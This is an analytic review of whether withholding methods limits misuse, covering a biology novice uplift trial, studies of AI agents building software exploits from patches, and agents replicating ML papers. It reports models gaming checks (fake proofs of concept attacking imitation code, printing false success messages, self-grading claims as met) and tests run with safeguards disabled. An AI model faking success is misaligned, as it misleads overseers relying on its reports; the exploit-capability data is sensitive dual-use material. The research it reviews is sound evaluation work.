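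Defenders can therefore apply for the details, which they could not have done under the redaction first proposed for the bird flu papers. Unlike in the botulinum case, the decision to share them also no longer rests with authors, who may gain from keeping rivals waiting.

Ordinary readers of the *Science* article can follow its argument, but only scientists with access to the data and code can rerun the analysis to check whether the software missed the sequences and whether the updates caught them. The files don't show whether the redesigned proteins would work, because the team designed them only on a computer, and making them to find out could be dangerous. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied this question using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Other laboratories could do similar experiments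 without seeing the restricted data. However, Wittmann and Horvitz worked on both studies, so an independent group has yet to do this check.

A specialist who read the *Science* article could probably attempt something similar with existing design tools, so the restricted tiers may not delay such a person for long. Keeping the work secret for two years before publication probably gave more protection, because the software makers used that time to prepare updates. If the team had published only the concept in 2023, a capable attacker could have started work before the updates were ready. The updates also have limits. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which newly designed proteins might be dangerous remains a major challenge.

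No public assessment of the tiered arrangement seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. A useful one would include the number of applicants and how many the committee has refused, because approving nearly everyone gives little protection. It would also include how long decisions take, since access is not much use to defenders if they wait a year for an answer.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Someone who obtained a dangerous design would still have to do the laboratory work, where a lack of tacit knowledge should matter most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a language model can make up for that lack.

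The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers, were turned off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

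The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

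Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the group with language models had a higher completion rate. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and users.

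The low success rate in both groups is the more useful result for assessing the recipe claim. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, although all of them could read online textbooks and published research and watch videos of laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, which fits Collins's account of the laser builders. The models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

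The barrier varied by task. More than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Nine participants completed the core tasks without a teacher. At a success rate of 6%, about 60 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed. Outside the trial, the number would probably be lower, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

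The trial did not compare people who had a complete, tested procedure with people who had only a concept, so it can't show how much protection a journal gains by removing a paper's methods. No group had an experienced colleague to ask, so the trial also didn't measure how much the missing practical skill would have helped.

Developers have also released stronger models since summer 2025, and users have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially if people combine language models with tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could supply part of the manual skill that most participants lacked.

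## Software vulnerabilities from public description to working attack

When someone reports a security flaw, or vulnerability, it usually gets a number and a short description in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catalogue gained over 40,000 entries in 2024.

Suppose a photo viewer has a flaw in how it reads captions. The public description might say only that a faulty caption can crash the viewer. The patch is the change that removes the flaw, and anyone who compares the program before and after it can see which part changed. A proof of concept is a photograph that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the viewer. An exploit also gives an attacker something useful, such as control of the computer used to open the photograph.

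The public description of a vulnerability corresponds to the concept in an AI paper, and the proof of concept and the exploit correspond to the working details. The patch falls between them because it shows where the flaw is but not how to exploit it. Software makers can withhold a proof of concept indefinitely, but they have to release the patch to protect their users.

Users take time to install patches. A flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some devices is called an N-day vulnerability.

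### Records of disclosure and attack

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Software makers released their patches together, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference the following month. These researchers already knew which system was affected and could study the patches, and within weeks one of them published a guess that was essentially right. Working attack code soon followed.

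The silence gave administrators some time to install the patches, but less than Kaminsky had asked for. The case supports the claim that experts can reconstruct working details from a general idea, although here they also had a patch to work from. It shows that such an agreement is fragile, since one correct public guess ended it.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) lists some intervals between patch and attack. In 2017 the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products, appeared about two weeks after the patch. In 2020 the security company Mandiant analysed 25 N-day vulnerabilities and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

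These intervals don't show how long it takes to build an exploit from a patch. The makers of WannaCry used exploit code that had leaked online about a month after the patch, so for half of the 59 days they may have lacked a recipe to copy. The worm appeared four weeks after the leak, which fits the recipe claim. But attackers may also wait for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the record omits undetected attacks.

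Researchers could go beyond single cases by counting attacks on many flaws before and after someone publishes exploit code. This would require a reliable list of the flaws that have public code, but estimates of how many do differ widely. Gezgin and colleagues, citing a 2020 analysis, state that only a small fraction of publicly disclosed flaws come with a proof of concept. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which nearly half of disclosed flaws lack a reproducible proof of concept, which would leave more than half with one.

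Fake exploits make it harder to count real ones. *Death by 20k PoCs*, the security company VulnCheck's review of exploits posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes some pages with AI-written text but no code and others with AI-written code that does not work. A researcher who counts these pages as published exploits will underestimate the effect of real ones.

Even a perfect list would leave a selection problem, because people prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers also want to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attractive flaws and 900 dull ones, and that attackers exploit 30% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the dull ones, whether or not anyone has published code. If researchers publish exploit code for half of the attractive flaws and 5% of the dull ones, attackers will exploit about 16% of the flaws with published code and about 3% of those without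 it, even though publication had no effect.

| | Flaws | Expected number exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code published | 95 | 15.45 | about 16% |
| No code published | 905 | 23.55 | about 2.6% |

In this example, attackers are six times as likely to exploit a flaw if code for it has been published, even though publication has no effect. Researchers can estimate the effect of publication more accurately by comparing flaws of similar severity in similar products, but they can't measure everything that makes a flaw attractive to attackers.

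Comparing the same flaw before and after publication avoids that problem but has others. Someone may publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. Security companies also use published code to help their products detect attacks, so they may record more attacks afterwards only because they detect a larger share of them. Publicity, patches and exploit code often appear within days of one another, so it is hard to tell which prompted the attacks.

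Releasing real exploits at random would help show whether publication causes attacks or whether exploits tend to be published for flaws that would be attacked anyway, but no responsible researcher would do that. AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, allow a safer version of the experiment. A researcher can give the same agent the same flaw in an isolated copy of the software in each trial, and vary only what the agent reads.

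### Experiments with models from 2024 and early 2025

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could exploit 15 real software flaws. They gave it a web browser, a command line and a few other tools. With the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%). Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

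A description probably gave the agent more than a hint about where to look, because without one it correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of those five. The gap therefore may not fit the first row of the cost model, where the concept is the hard part. The agent could also search the web, and a description would have helped it find any instructions that other people had published. Fang and colleagues do not report whether it found any.

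The researchers withheld their prompt, which was about two pages long, and offered to share it on request. They cited ethical reasons. They had also told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompt. The paper left out little else. It names the tools and the public framework they used, and the whole agent took only 91 lines of code. A programmer could have rebuilt it in a day or so and then experimented with prompts.

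Fang and colleagues could not tell why another team's agent had performed much worse on similar tasks, because that team had not released its details. They suspected that the difference was in the prompt. If they were right, they withheld the most important part of their own agent when they withheld its prompt, but they also left readers unable to check their explanation.

Zhao and colleagues tested more levels of disclosure. They collected 100 flaws in web applications and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write a proof of concept for each. The models first received only the public description, then the patch as well, and then also the full text of the files it changed. In later tests, the researchers added other relevant parts of the program, which they picked out by hand, and finally worked examples, step-by-step prompts and feedback on failed attempts.

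| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and affected files | 21% | 34% |
| Relevant functions from elsewhere in the program as well | 38% | 54% |
| Better prompts and feedback as well | 68% | 72% |

Each additional layer helped, and none made the others unnecessary, which makes it hard to draw a single line between a safe idea and a dangerous detail. Some descriptions also went beyond the general idea. In three of the eight successes from descriptions alone, the text included explicit details of how to exploit the flaw. In the other five, it clearly identified the cause, often down to the affected component and input.

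The 8% here and the 87% in the earlier experiment are not directly comparable, because the two teams tested and scored their models differently. GPT-4 could try an attack, see it fail and change it, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models at first had to write an answer without testing it. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, while Zhao and colleagues required all three attempts to work. An agent that succeeded independently in 40% of attempts at every flaw, which was GPT-4's overall rate, would score 92% under Fang and colleagues' rule (1 − 0.6⁵) and about 6% under Zhao and colleagues' (0.4³). The real effect of the scoring rules was probably smaller, because Zhao and colleagues had set their models to give nearly the same answer each time.

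Missing context caused most of the failures. In 86% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, for example, the model had not seen the code that leads from a public page of the website to the faulty part. The software was open source, so the missing code was publicly available. Current agents can search a whole program and test their own work. The 8% therefore reflects the limits of that set-up and of models that companies have since replaced, and is not a reliable estimate of how much protection a brief description gives today.

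### Building exploits from patches in 2026

In *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent received only the patch for each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The agent could read the kernel's source code and test its ideas on a virtual machine, but could not search the internet. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it triggered 56 of the flaws in a single run. Each attempt, including the failures, cost about $4 and took 19 minutes on average. Further attempts brought the total to 64.

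All 100 flaws came from a Google competition in which people had already exploited them, so the agent never spent time on a flaw that couldn't be triggered. The agent also only had to cause a crash. Turning a crash into an exploit is usually much harder, and Anthropic's study measured both steps.

Xiao and colleagues tested several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable when they published in June 2026. They began with 18 patches to the part of Mozilla's Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each patch, the models received the source code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the software from before and after the patch. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the fix because it could have revealed part of how to attack the flaw. They also withheld the advisory text and the original report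 of the flaw, and gave the models no internet access.

Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws and a working exploit for eight. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. Those times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and seem to be calculated as if the attempts ran in parallel, so a person who tried one flaw after another would need longer. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public, exploited two of the flaws.

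The team then tested the models on 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is secret. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The models worked on a live copy of Windows and received the compiled program from before and after each patch, Microsoft's advisory, a list of the functions that had changed, and the output of a tool that partly reconstructs source code.

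Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the Windows flaws for about $2,200 in computing charges and built complete exploits for eight of them for another $15,700, or roughly $2,000 per exploit, including failures. None of the other models completed one. Fang and colleagues estimated $8.80 per exploit in 2024, but most of their targets were websites and small packages, which are much easier to attack than the core of an operating system.

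Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one that had the lowest rating. Administrators who use the ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be relying on an outdated estimate of how hard the flaws are to exploit.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and it benefits if customers and governments regard them as powerful. To count as a success, a Firefox exploit had to read a secret from a file it should not have been able to reach, and had to fail on the patched version. For Windows, the researchers reran each exploit on a fresh machine. These checks make false successes unlikely, but outsiders did not choose the flaws or repeat the tests.

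*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, tested other recent models on 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received only the compiled programs from before and after each patch, with no source code or description. The table shows the results beside Anthropic's.

| Model and test | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
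| Claude Opus 4.8, Firefox | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Windows | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| GPT-5.6, CyberBinGym | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5, CyberBinGym | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Kimi K3, CyberBinGym | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Every model triggered far more flaws than it exploited, though the table doesn't rank the models fairly because the flaws and materials differ from row to row. Some flaws may be impossible to exploit, but that would explain only part of the gap, since Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 mostly failed even on the 22 flaws that at least one agent had exploited.

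Wijayadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on 20 of the flaws with and without access to the patched program. With access, the agent triggered 18 flaws and exploited five, compared with 11 and two without it. The patched program helped the agent locate the flaw and check that an input crashed only the old version.

The gain in exploits may be partly luck. When GPT-5.6 attempted each of 20 tasks three times, it produced a working exploit in 11.7% of attempts, barely more than the 10% it achieved without the patched program. It triggered the flaw in 68% of attempts, against 55% without the patched program. If the repeated attempts used comparable tasks and included the patched program, as the main tests did, the patch helped, but less than the single comparison suggests.

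The agents' logs are better evidence that patches mattered. Wijayadi and colleagues read the logs of all 26 successful exploits. In 17 of them, the patch had led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven others, the agent studied the patch and then turned to a different part of the program, sometimes because it judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful. In the remaining two, the researchers could not determine the patch's role.

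Adding a written description made little difference. On 50 flaws, GPT-5.6's exploit rate fell from 24% to 20%, a difference of two flaws that is probably noise, and Kimi K3 went from no exploits to one. A description seems to help little when an agent can already compare the two versions of the program. Descriptions helped GPT-4 a great deal in 2024, but that agent had no patch to study.

A patch also reveals more than the idea behind an AI paper usually does. It narrows the search to particular lines of an existing program, and the attacker can test each guess within seconds. Someone who reads that a company has trained a better voice-cloning model has nothing comparable to examine. These success rates are therefore better evidence of what happens when a paper includes a full method and a working system than of what people can do with an idea alone.

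### Checking whether the exploits work

Language models sometimes produce false reports of success, so the results depend on how researchers check them. Gezgin and colleagues investigated this by having three models write proofs of concept for 20 flaws in software written in Java. Their system accepted a proof of concept if it ran without an error, printed a success message and, in most runs, reached a part of the software that the researchers' tools had marked as suspicious.

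The system accepted 116 of 338 attempts. The researchers then compared each accepted program with the known location of the flaw and found that only 65 had reached it. Of the other 51 (44%), some produced the expected result themselves, and others contained an imitation of the faulty software and attacked that.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, adds that the team inspected the proofs of concept by hand and found 71.5% of them invalid. The abstract applies this figure to successful and failed programs together, but the main text applies it only to those that had passed the automatic checks. The revised version, *PoC-Gym*, presented at a workshop in June, instead emphasises the 65 valid attempts, which covered 12 of the 20 flaws. The 44% is easier to interpret because the team compared every accepted program with a known location.

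This test used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and a small model that OpenAI released openly, all from 2025. Newer models may cheat less or succeed more often. But the problem lies partly in the checking, and a better model could also be better at passing a weak check.

The criticism applies most directly to studies that accept a program's own output as evidence of success. FaultLine, an earlier system, relied on such output, which Gezgin and colleagues note can indicate success even when the program has not triggered the flaw. The criticism also applies to the GitHub exploits that VulnCheck reviewed, and to any statistics that count exploit pages without running the code.

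The main experiments described above are less exposed to it:

- Fang and colleagues judged by hand whether each exploit had worked, and Zhao and colleagues ran every proof of concept themselves.
- Pu and colleagues required a crash of the whole kernel. They inspected the successes of their main model by hand, reclassified cases of cheating as failures, and then used automatic rules to catch similar cases in other runs.
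- Wijayadi and colleagues checked that each input affected only the unpatched program. They also audited the successful exploits by hand and rejected any that had obtained the secret by a shortcut.
- Anthropic required its models to obtain something that only a real exploit should reach, and used a language model to look for cheating in the Windows tests.

Anthropic's check for cheating is in one respect the weakest of these, because one language model can miss a trick that another invented. But Anthropic also used a mechanical test that a model could not pass by printing a message. The validity problem is a good reason to distrust headlines about AI-written exploits in general, though it probably does not explain Anthropic's main results.

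### Delays and remaining barriers

Anthropic's timings give a rough idea of what a software maker gains by withholding a proof of concept. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of the 18 Firefox flaws within 40 minutes. If Mozilla had published one with each patch, an attacker using that model would have saved less than an hour on any of those 13 flaws and about three hours on another. A published proof of concept would have been considerably more valuable for the remaining four, which the model never triggered.

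Withholding a finished exploit still gives more protection than withholding a proof of concept. Both belong to the recipe, but by mid-2026 exploits were often still harder to reconstruct than proofs of concept, which had come to take little effort. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows ones. If exploits for those flaws are possible, publishing one would give attackers something they could not get from the model in three attempts.

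Attackers with weaker models would benefit more from either. Claude Opus 4.5, the weakest model in Anthropic's Firefox test, produced only two proofs of concept. The tests with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control who uses it, but it exploited none of the 100 flaws unless it also had a description.

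How much the time saved matters depends on how quickly users install patches. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. If an expert needed 30 days to build an exploit, nearly every enrolled device would be safe before the exploit was ready. If an agent needs 12 hours, a device that waits for the forced restart is exposed for ten and a half days. Withholding a proof of concept that an agent can reconstruct in 40 minutes would shorten that exposure by only 40 minutes, while cutting the wait to four days would shorten it by a week.

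Many systems take much longer than 11 days. Pu and colleagues note that fixes to the Linux kernel often take dozens of days, and occasionally more than half a year, to reach the versions people use. Wijayadi and colleagues cite a study which found that 3% of the most popular secure websites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, almost two months after the public learned of it. Medical devices and factory equipment can be even slower, because their owners can install updates only at fixed times or through the manufacturer.

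Firefox updates itself quickly, but Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users receive them. The median wait for the patches in Anthropic's study was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates. A shorter wait helps even when attackers need only the patch to build a working attack.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit is only one part of a real attack. The attacker also has to find computers that still run the old version, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine. The Firefox exploits attacked one component running on its own, so an attacker would still have to deal with the rest of the browser.

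Standard protections can stop exploits that work in a test. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and turned on safeguards that many software makers already use. The agent could still trigger 15 of the 20 flaws but completed only two exploits. Some of the drop in completed exploits came from ordinary variation between runs and technical failures in the test rather than from the safeguards.

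Anthropic claims that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. This claim goes somewhat further than its evidence. In the study, specialists chose suitable flaws, prepared the compiled programs for analysis and built a test machine that reported every crash. An amateur would have to do this work alone or get an agent to do it, and the study did not test whether an amateur could do either.

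All these experiments used flaws that were already public. People who know of an unpatched flaw usually agree to keep it secret while they prepare a patch, an arrangement known as an embargo. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, September 2026) quoted an open-source developer who had used his own AI agents to find an exploit after learning only roughly what the flaw was. He could have used the exploit well before the public patch was available.

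This is one person's account of one flaw, and he knew more about such software than most attackers would. It resembles the DNS case, except that an agent anyone might run made the guess, and it had no patch to study. If his experience is typical, people who share a vague warning during an embargo may be disclosing too much, even if they withhold the proof of concept.

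## Experiments on replicating machine-learning papers

Readers of an AI paper published without its code still have the results and a description of the method. Researchers can measure how much protection withholding the code gives by having people or AI agents try to replicate harmless papers. The exploit-writing agents had a working program to examine, but someone replicating a paper may have only its text.

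The first baseline comes from a human reader, Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had replicated 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Keeping all the code private would therefore have stopped him from replicating at most the other 93, and probably fewer, because some of those papers may have been wrong or may have failed to replicate even with the code.

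Raff's success rate was about twice what Gundersen and colleagues achieved without code, perhaps because he had far more practice and they spent at most 40 hours on each paper. Neither result is much evidence of how well a less skilled reader would do.

### Removing functions from working code

With AI agents, researchers can vary how much code is missing while keeping the papers the same. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) did this with a test called AutoExperiment. The test used four papers that other researchers had already replicated, with functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) removed from the papers' original working code. The removed functions averaged 26 lines.

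The agent received the paper with its numerical results deleted, the code with some functions missing, and the command that starts the experiment. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. It passed if all its results were within 5% of those from the original program.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
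| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most of the models almost never passed. Multiplying the success rates for single functions predicts most of this sharp drop. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet restores any one function 36.5% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will restore two functions about 13% of the time and all five less than 1% of the time.

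The same multiplication means that this kind of protection weakens quickly as agents improve. An agent that restored each function 95% of the time would restore all five in 77% of attempts. Missing code can therefore stop a mediocre agent almost completely but hinder a good one only slightly. Companies have since replaced all four models, and Kim and colleagues allowed each attempt only 30 minutes and $1 of model use.

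They also ran GPT-4o with and without access to the paper. When one function was missing, GPT-4o often did fairly well from the code alone, presumably because the surrounding program shows what the function has to do. The paper's text helped more as more functions were missing. Code and text can partly replace each other, so a reviewer who removes the code makes the method description more valuable to anyone rebuilding the system.

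Agents also recovered missing details by trial and error. Their first attempts crashed 69% of the time, but they could read the error message and try again. When GPT-4o had to follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its next action, its pass rate with one function missing fell from 35.3% to 8.3%.

Even with five functions removed, the agent had the original file structure and the names of the missing functions. AutoExperiment therefore does not test the case where a reader has only the paper.

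### PaperBench

Starace and colleagues tested that case in 2025 with PaperBench, a set of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent must write the whole program and run the experiments without the authors' code. A language model then marks the attempt against a detailed checklist that the team developed with the papers' authors. The score is the weighted share of the checklist that the attempt satisfies, so a score of 30% does not mean that the agent replicated 30% of the papers.

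Machine-learning PhDs scored 41% within 48 hours. Later papers report that the best agent at the time scored 21% (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*) or 27% (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*). These figures may refer to different agents or different subsets of the papers being replicated. The PhDs also missed more than half of the marks, so a low score partly reflects how much work a full replication takes.

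Chen and colleagues also report newer average scores: 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and 33.7% for their own system, AiScientist, running GLM-5, which cost about $12 per paper. Scores varied widely between papers, with Codex scoring 57% on one and 1.5% on another. AiScientist's 33.7% is not strictly comparable with the PhDs' 41%, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and that model did not exist when Starace and colleagues tested the PhDs.

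AiScientist divides the work among several agents, which keep their plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files. Without those files, its score fell by 6.4 points. Better organisation can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of working without code, even when the agents learn nothing new about the paper.

*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score of 73.7%, but on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, not the experimental results. Agents may now be able to implement most of what a paper describes and still struggle to reproduce its results.

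How ReproAgent fills gaps in a paper matters more for reviewers than its score. Papers often leave out conventions that specialists take for granted, such as the usual way to prepare a well-known dataset. ReproAgent looks for these in public code from related projects, though the benchmark's rules bar it from using the original authors' code. Hu and colleagues' tests without this search suggest that it contributed to the score. The students who copied GPT-2 did much the same by hand when they borrowed Grover's settings.

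### RECLAIM

In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues published RECLAIM, a test containing 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The papers are sorted into three groups of almost equal size by what was released with them. Papers in the first group have public code, data and weights. Those in the second have public code and data but no weights, so an agent has to train the model. Those in the third have public data but no code, so the agent also has to write the program.

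The equal group sizes don't reflect the conference as a whole. Of the 687 papers that an automated classifier could check, 33% belonged in the first group, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. The rest were not experimental or depended on something outsiders could not get.

For each paper, the team chose in advance one number that would support the main claim, and picked the experiment that would produce it with the least computing. For a paper on adapting image-recognition models, for instance, an agent had to reach an accuracy of 79.42%, within a set tolerance, on one standard collection of images. The agent received the paper, the target, links to whatever the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. It had to install the software, work out the configuration and manage the computing itself.

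A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited each run's logs and outputs, treating the agent's own report as unverified. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with those scores.

Four agents each attempted every paper once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest overall, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better without code.

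| Authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 4 (12%) | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

All four agents did worst without code. In total, they matched the target in 13 of 132 attempts without code (10%) and in 60 of 268 with it (22%).

Missing weights made less difference. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 41% to 27%, but with groups this small, that could be chance. For each of the other three agents, the success rates on the first two groups differed by at most nine percentage points. However, the team had given the agents enough computing time to train the models, which not every reader could afford.

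#### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The fall from 41% to 15% may overstate the effect of withholding code. The three groups contain different papers. Authors who release no code may work on more complicated methods or describe them less carefully, and some may have results that nobody could repeat. Agents would then do badly on those papers even if the authors later released the code. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training, which would raise their success rate on the first two groups.

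There could also be a bias in the other direction. Authors who publish their code may leave details out of the paper that readers can find there. If a reviewer removed the code, such a paper might be harder to rebuild than one written to stand alone. A cleaner experiment would take papers that have code and hide it from half of the agents. AutoExperiment comes close to this design, but with only four papers and weaker models.

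RECLAIM probably also understates what agents could do by autumn 2026. To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, which include the strongest closed models. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the choice of agent can matter a great deal even when code is available. They gave agents the data and code from 54 social-science papers and set 221 tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of them right, while Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Apart from a few impossible tasks, the researchers chose results that the supplied code could reproduce, so these scores don't predict how the same agents would do on RECLAIM. Stronger agents would presumably raise RECLAIM's success rates, but the gap between papers with and without code could widen or narrow.

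Because each agent attempted each paper only once, the results also don't show whether repeated attempts would help. DeepSeek's 12% without code could mean that it can replicate the same 12% of papers every time and the rest never, in which case withholding code would fully protect most papers from that agent. It could also mean that each attempt has a 12% chance of success on any paper. Someone who tried 20 times would then have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88²⁰), at a cost of roughly $240 given RECLAIM's average of about $12 per run.

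AutoExperiment suggests that the truth lies between these extremes. On tasks with one function missing, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 48.2% when Kim and colleagues counted the best of five. If each attempt had an independent 35.3% chance of success, the rate would have risen to 89%. Repetition helped, but the model seems to have been unable to do many of the tasks however often it tried.

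#### Failures with computing time to spare

Most of the failed attempts in RECLAIM ended before their computing time ran out, using 29% of it on average. The agents did especially badly on the 12 papers with the largest time budgets, where they matched one target in 48 attempts and used only 6% of the available time.

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 runs, the agent carried out the wrong experiment. These two mistakes occurred in almost half of the attempts without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually checked a component against a figure in the paper before using much computing time on it.

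Missing information only partly explains these failures. A user could tell an agent to check its work and keep going, and the two stronger agents skipped the checks less often than the two weaker ones. Some of the protection gained by leaving out code could therefore disappear even if no one publishes more. The agents' checks also depend on the results in the paper, so a reviewer who removes the code but leaves in every intermediate result gives anyone trying to replicate the work a good way to find mistakes.

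### Exact results and usable capabilities

An agent can fail RECLAIM's test and still build something that works. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these failures were the agent's fault, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines. Differences in hardware or in the random choices made during training could explain some of them.

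Counting these runs as successes roughly doubles both rates. The agents would have succeeded in 28 of 132 attempts (21%) without code and in 121 of 268 (45%) with it. Missing code still halves the success rate, but a paper without code looks considerably less secure against replication.

How much a near miss in replication matters depends on the capability. If someone rebuilds the photo-compression program from its paper and the copy shrinks pictures to an eighth of their usual size instead of a tenth, the replication has failed, but the program still saves most of the disk space. A text generator slightly worse than GPT-2 could likewise still write spam, but an exploit that almost works may be useless.

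Matching a paper's reported number can also overstate what the agent has achieved. RECLAIM uses the cheapest experiment that supports each paper's claim. Someone who reproduces the reported accuracy with a small model may still lack the money or engineering skill to train a large one. A program that scores well on one image dataset may also do badly on the images its user cares about.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, found that exact numbers can vary widely even between successful replications. In their July study, Codex with GPT-5.4 made three separate attempts to replicate each of four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover scientific equations. It was not allowed to use the papers' original code. Their procedure required it to list each paper's claims, record every run and link each result to evidence.

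All 12 attempts finished, each taking between 1.2 and 13 hours. The agent marked all 158 claims on its lists as matched, but it had chosen both the claims and the standard for judging each one. In a separate analysis, Hans and Bilionis checked 39 numerical results against their own thresholds, which they based on the accuracy reported in the papers, and 37 fell within them.

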